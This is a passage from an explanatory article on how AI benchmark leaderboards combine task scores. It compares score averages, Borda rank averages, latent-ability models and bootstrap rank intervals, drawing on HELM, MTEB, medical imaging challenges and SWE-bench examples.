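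Changing the expert who drew the reference outlines, which is comparable to changing the grader of a language benchmark, had a similar effect. In 13 comparisons between experts, the order of the teams changed in 15% of cases with the Dice coefficient and in 46% and 62% with the two Hausdorff distances. All these figures are for averaged scores, so they do not show whether averaging ranks would have kept the order more stable with a new expert.

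Many competitions that average scores before ranking teams ignore missing results, which rewards teams for leaving out their worst ones. Maier-Hein and colleagues checked what would have happened if teams had withheld every outline with a Dice score below 0.5. A quarter of the 419 losing programs would have moved into first place. In 9% of the tasks, any team could have won this way.

Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2021) packaged the redrawing method as software in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*. They give examples that show when the choice of scheme is likely to matter, but do not report which scheme is steadier. In one competition they constructed, five programs score in separate bands, such as 0.9 to 1 and 0.8 to 0.9, on all 50 test cases. The programs finish in the same order on every case, so averaging first and ranking first give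 that same order for any redrawn set of cases.

Their real example is the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a competition where 19 programs handled scans of ten different parts of the body. On a task with many test cases, different ranking methods gave similar orders, and the winner stayed first in all 1,000 redraws. The order depended much more on the ranking method in another task, which had only ten test cases and almost perfect scores for most programs. One program's 95% interval on that task ran from fourth to thirteenth place.

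The programs differed widely on three of those ten cases. Wiesenfarth and colleagues suggest that these cases strongly affected the ranking by mean score, which differed considerably from a ranking based on pairwise significance tests. But they had no independent way to tell whether the three cases were flukes or the only ones hard enough to separate the programs.

In some later competitions, rank-based orders were stable under redrawing. *LNQ 2023 challenge* (2024), a competition on outlining lymph nodes in the chest, ranked the teams on each test case and averaged the ranks, and the winner stayed first in every redraw. *CrossMoDA 2021 challenge*, on a tumour near the inner ear, reports a median τ of 1 over 1,000 redraws. These results are compatible with Maier-Hein and colleagues' finding, because a large enough lead is safe even under a less robust scheme.

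### The comparisons side by side

None of these teams re-tested the same language models on the same tasks and compared the score average with the rank average, so their evidence on ordinary measurement noise is indirect.

| Study | Disturbance | Reference ordering | Steadier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombo and colleagues, simulation | Reversed tasks with wider gaps than the others | True order | Two-level Borda |
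| Colombo and colleagues, simulation | One task on a larger scale | True order | Both Borda methods |
| Colombo and colleagues, GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME | Random removal of tasks | Each method's own order on all tasks | Borda count |
| Colombo and colleagues, machine-written text | Random removal of quality measures | Each method's own order on all measures | Both Borda methods |
| Gul and Bhat | Random noise in every metric | Each rule's own noise-free order | Scores divided by their size (MOORA, TOPSIS, EDAS) |
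| Gul and Bhat | Removal of one metric | Each rule's own order on all metrics | Z-score, then Borda count |
| Gul and Bhat | Removal of one dataset | Metrics on the missing dataset | Score-based rules, by a small margin |
| Maier-Hein and colleagues | Redrawn test cases | Each scheme's own winner on all cases | Averaging scores, then ranking |

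## What do leaderboards use now, and can a third method do better?

The published comparisons don't settle whether to average scores or ranks, and two well-known leaderboards have made opposite choices. HELM's developers chose mean scores over mean win rates for a new general leaderboard in 2025. MTEB, a benchmark of embedding models, orders its entries by Borda count.

### HELM: from win rates to mean scores

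HELM began with win rates because its tasks used different metrics. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) describe a version that combined accuracy with word-overlap scores and BLEU, a measure of translation quality. They considered a plain average easy to understand but "dubious semantically", since a point of BLEU is not the same as a point of accuracy. A win means the same on any metric, but they noted the drawback that a win rate depends on which models are compared.

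In March 2025 HELM's developers released HELM Capabilities, which tested 22 models on five tasks and ranked them by mean score. Stanford CRFM (2025), the research center behind HELM, gave two reasons for the change: the earlier method made a model's result depend on the other models tested, and small variations in a task's scores can invert ranks. The change was practical because four of the five metrics were already shares of correct answers between 0 and 1, and the developers rescaled the fifth, a grade from 1 to 10, to the same range.

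A later HELM leaderboard, for tasks with very long inputs, illustrates the second reason. The table lists its five best models by mean score. The rank averages come from ranking these five against one another, with tied models sharing their positions, and are not HELM's own.

| Model | SQuAD questions | HotPotQA questions | Novels, multiple choice | Novels, summary | Finding an item in a conversation | Score average | Rank average |
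|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.588 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.530 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.151 | 0.216 | 0.527 | 3.2 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.146 | 0.256 | 0.525 | 3.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.519 | 3.2 |

GPT-4.1 comes first by both methods, but GPT-4.1 mini is second by score average and last by rank average. On HotPotQA, mini leads Maverick by 0.09 and ranks 2.5 places higher. On the conversation task, Maverick leads mini by only 0.007 but ranks 2 places higher. If Maverick had scored 0.002 higher on the conversation task, its score average would have risen by 0.0004, but it would have overtaken Gemini on that task and moved 0.4 places ahead of it in the rank average.

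The score average has its own bias in this table. The five scores on the summary task span only 0.028, while those on HotPotQA span 0.15, so the summary task has about a fifth as much influence.

Changing to mean scores also didn't make the top ranking on HELM Capabilities reliable. Gemini 2.0 Flash led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.679 to 0.674, on tasks with between 448 and 1,000 questions each. If we treat all five scores as accuracies near 70% and use Wang's rule of thumb for gaps, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.008. With a true gap of 0.005, the worse model would come out ahead about a quarter of the time.

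The long-input leaderboard dates from September 2025. An Arabic leaderboard followed in December and also reports mean scores. HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

### MTEB: counting places across many tasks

MTEB, like HELM at first, has to combine scores from different metrics. It tests embedding models on search, clustering, classification and other kinds of task, each with its own metric, and its multilingual version has hundreds of tasks. Borda count puts the results on a common scale by using each model's rank on a task instead of its score. CodeSOTA's *Embeddings* page, last reviewed in October 2026, describes a table of ten models from November 2025, ordered by Borda rank rather than by the mean over tasks.

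The number of tasks helps explain why the two projects could reasonably disagree. With HELM Capabilities' 22 models and five tasks, a model that drops from first to last on one task loses 21/5 = 4.2 places in its rank average. With the same models and 100 tasks, it would lose 0.21 places. Using more tasks therefore reduces the random reshuffling that bothered HELM's developers, but not the influence of other models.

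Adding tasks helps less if many of them measure the same thing, because each near-duplicate adds another vote for the same order. *MMTEB* (2025), which introduced the multilingual version, uses correlations between tasks to choose a smaller but diverse set that preserves the models' relative ranking. The same table also lists a mean over all tasks and a mean over task types. The mean over types keeps a type with many tasks from dominating, but a Borda count over individual tasks does not.

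### Repairing the score average

Fixed reference points, such as the ends of HELM's scale from 1 to 10, remove the units without letting other models affect the result. But choosing the endpoints also sets each task's weight. GPQA, one of the HELM Capabilities tasks, has four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. If the scale began at 25% instead of 0, every gap between models on GPQA would grow by a third. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options, so its gaps would grow by up to a ninth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score on both tasks, so starting their scales at the guessing score, which is equally reasonable, would have narrowed or even reversed Gemini's lead.

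Another fix is to limit the influence of extreme scores. The median is a model's middle score, or the average of the middle two. Atari researchers long used it because a few games dominated the mean. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that a method could score zero on almost half the games without changing its median. They recommended the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. They applied it to the pooled results of several training runs on every game.

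Both measures can be much less stable than the mean under ordinary noise. Suppose A is 1 point better than B on each of twelve tasks, and the tasks differ so much in difficulty that noise never changes which tasks have the middle scores. Each score has independent noise of 1.265 points, as before.

| Summary | Scores that count | Standard error for one model | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
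| Mean | 12 | 0.37 | 2.6% |
| Interquartile mean | 6 | 0.52 | 8.5% |
| Median | 2 | 0.89 | 21.5% |

The median averages the noise over only two tasks here, so adding more tasks of this kind wouldn't make it any more precise.

Protection against a wrong score also depends on how much the tasks differ. If a model scores about the same on every task, a crash barely affects its median. But suppose its twelve scores are 35, 40, 45 and so on up to 90, and the run that should have scored 90 crashes and records 0. The mean falls from 62.5 to 55. The median and the interquartile mean, which also start at 62.5, both fall to 57.5 because the crash moves every remaining score up one position in the sorted list. Subtracting each task's average first would bring the scores closer together and restore most of the protection. However, the other models could then affect the order again, because their scores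 would help determine which of a model's scores count as extreme.

### Majorities and weights

Pairwise majority compares models A and B without influence from other models, and one wrong score can change only one win in that comparison. However, it can produce cycles, and it uses less information than a rank average because it ignores which models finish between A and B.

Weighting tasks by signal relative to noise deals directly with saturated tasks and noisy tasks on a large scale. The measured spread on a task includes noise, so someone choosing weights first has to remove it:

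true variance between models ≈ measured variance − (standard error of a score)²

In the earlier table of four models, the saturated task had a measured variance of 0.017 and a squared standard error of 0.19. Subtracting the squared error from the variance gives a negative number, so there is no sign of a real spread and the task should get no weight. On the other task, the same subtraction gives about 167 − 2 = 165, so nearly all of the spread is real.

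With only a few models, these estimates are very noisy, and the weights can change whenever a new model is added. A leaderboard can reduce this problem by fixing its weights in advance, using an earlier set of models. But a task too hard for every current model still has no spread in its scores and so gets no weight, even if readers are waiting for the first model to solve it.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

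Latent-ability models treat a score as evidence about two unknown quantities, the ability of the AI model and the difficulty of the task. The approach comes from item response theory, which test designers use to compare people who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this equation:

expected score of model i on task t = σ(slope(t) × [ability(i) − difficulty(t)])

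Here each task is a whole benchmark, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with ability.

The method estimates abilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the squared errors between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Only differences between abilities and difficulties matter, and the scale is arbitrary, so the researchers fix one benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. Epoch AI, a research organization, uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index and rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

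The fit leaves missing scores out of the sum of errors. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the table was empty. In the earlier example, model A scored 80 and 70 on two tasks and skipped a hard third one, while B scored 82, 72 and 30. With every slope set to 1 and no penalty, the fit puts A's ability about 0.11 below B's and predicts that A would score about 28% on the third task. B ranks first, as it should, and A gains nothing by skipping the task.

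The curve also reduces the influence of saturated benchmarks because it flattens near the top. At an expected score of 98%, it is about one-thirteenth as steep as at 50%, so an error of one point moves the model's estimated ability about one-thirteenth as far if we hold the difficulties and slopes fixed. But the version in the paper weights the squared errors equally, whether a benchmark has 50 questions or 1,000.

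The main weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Their fit underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and Gemini models' scores on a benchmark of locating photographs. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low index even if it is very capable in its own field.

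Unlike its score average, a model's index value can shift slightly when only other models' data have changed, because new results change the estimated difficulties. This could reorder two models that are nearly tied. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results per model to keep the values stable. Some results come from developers, who may choose flattering ones, so Epoch AI also uses its own tests and independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad.

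On a complete table, a simple latent model may produce the same ranking as the score average. The Rasch model, one of the simplest, gives every question the same slope, so the number of questions an evaluated model gets right determines its estimated ability. The Rasch ranking is therefore the same as the ranking by average score over those questions, and exactly as stable. In June 2025 Stanford CRFM confirmed the matching order on a dataset of online comments, where the two methods ranked all the models identically.

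The case for latent models therefore rests mostly on tables with missing scores. Ho and colleagues compared their ranking with users' impressions and with an independent measure of how long a task AI models can complete, and it agreed well with the second (R² = 0.85). That supports the index as a measure of ability, but it doesn't test whether the order would hold if the models were measured again. The deletion experiments with *ONEBench* and Hardy and colleagues' comparison with outside benchmarks come closer to testing this, and both favoured fitted models on sparse data.

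### Leaderboards without a full order

All these methods still rank models from first to last, even when the data don't show which of two neighbouring models is better. Some leaderboards now show that uncertainty. Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, gives each model a rank spread, which is the range of positions it could hold given the uncertainty in the ratings. Models can also share a rank. On a 2025 copy of LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated 1451, and a version of Claude Opus 4.1, rated 1446, were both ranked 1.

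A simple way to calculate such a range starts from a confidence interval for each model's score:

best possible position = 1 + number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's

worst possible position = M − number of models whose whole interval lies below it

If one of ten models is clearly better than A and six are clearly worse, A's range is second to fourth. The rule is cautious because two intervals can overlap a little even when the gap between the models is statistically significant.

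*SOTA or Luck?*, from November 2026, finds the range by resampling instead. It draws a random set of questions, ranks all the models on them, and repeats this thousands of times. A model's 80% rank interval is the range of its positions after dropping the best 10% and the worst 10%. The paper then groups models into tiers. The first tier starts with the leader and adds models in ranked order as long as all the intervals in the tier share at least one position. The first model that would break this rule starts the next tier.

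On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 systems and 500 software bugs, the top two systems each fixed 79.2% of the bugs. Each came first in about 30% of the resamples, and the third-placed system in 26%. The systems tied at positions 9 and 10 each had an interval from position 5 to 21. Thirteen systems shared the leading tier because all their intervals included position 6. Raising the certainty level from 80% to 95% expanded that tier to 24 systems.

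The paper is mainly about the winner's curse, the tendency of a winning score to be too high because luck helped it win. It puts the excess on SWE-bench Verified at 0.9 points. Seven of the thirteen increases in the record in 2025 were smaller than that. Averaging ranks wouldn't prevent this, since the top model in a noisy rank average is also likely to have been lucky.

The intervals are probably somewhat too wide for models that are far apart. Each resample consists of only 268 draws from the 500 bugs, with repeats allowed, because full-size resamples handle ties badly. Two equally good systems usually differ a little by chance, and full-size resamples reproduce that difference as if it were real. Smaller resamples add enough noise to hide it, but they also obscure real differences. In one of the paper's simulations, a system with a true success rate of 60% competed with one at 50% on 500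 questions. The better system would win about 99.9% of such tests, but it came first in only 96.9% of the resamples.

### How to test both averages on a real benchmark

The same idea can show which average is steadier on a particular benchmark. Statisticians call it the bootstrap. It requires the result for every model on every question, not just the total for each task. To measure the effect of having a limited number of questions:

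1. For each task, draw as many questions as it has, at random and with repeats allowed. Use the same draw for every model, so that an easy set of questions raises all the scores together.
2. Recalculate every model's score on every task.
3. Order the models by score average and, separately, by rank average.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times.
5. Compare each method's new orders with the order that the same method gives on the original data. Useful measures are Kendall's τ, the share of draws with a new leader, and each model's rank interval.

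If the questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, step 1 should draw whole groups. For models that build data dashboards, *DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026) similarly resamples whole assignments, so all the models' attempts at one assignment stay together.

One can measure the effect of the choice of tasks by drawing T tasks with repeats allowed and leaving their scores unchanged. The HELM leaderboard of long inputs has only five tasks, so it is possible to go through all 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely draws. GPT-4.1 mini, which has a higher score average than Llama 4 Maverick on the original tasks, stays ahead by that measure in 68% of the draws. Maverick has the better rank average in 64%, and the two tie in another 4%. The two methods disagree about which model is ahead, and neither gives a secure order.

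Redrawing questions and redrawing tasks measure different sources of noise, so their results shouldn't be merged without saying so. When each task has thousands of questions, redrawing the questions can leave the leaderboard almost unchanged even if redrawing the tasks can change its leader. Drawing tasks first and then questions within them measures the combined effect, which is relevant to a reader who sees the benchmark as a sample of everything the models might do.

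The bootstrap works less well when models are close together, because it adds new noise to scores that already contain some. Splitting the questions avoids this. Each task's questions are divided into two random halves, each method builds a leaderboard from each half, and τ is calculated between each method's two leaderboards. The method with the higher average τ over many splits is the more stable one on that benchmark. Scores from half the questions have about 1.4 times as much noise as scores from the full set, so both methods will look less stable than they are on all the questions.

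Neither procedure accounts for noise from the choice of grader or prompt. Measuring grader noise requires grading the answers again with another grader, and measuring prompt noise requires running the models again with reworded prompts.
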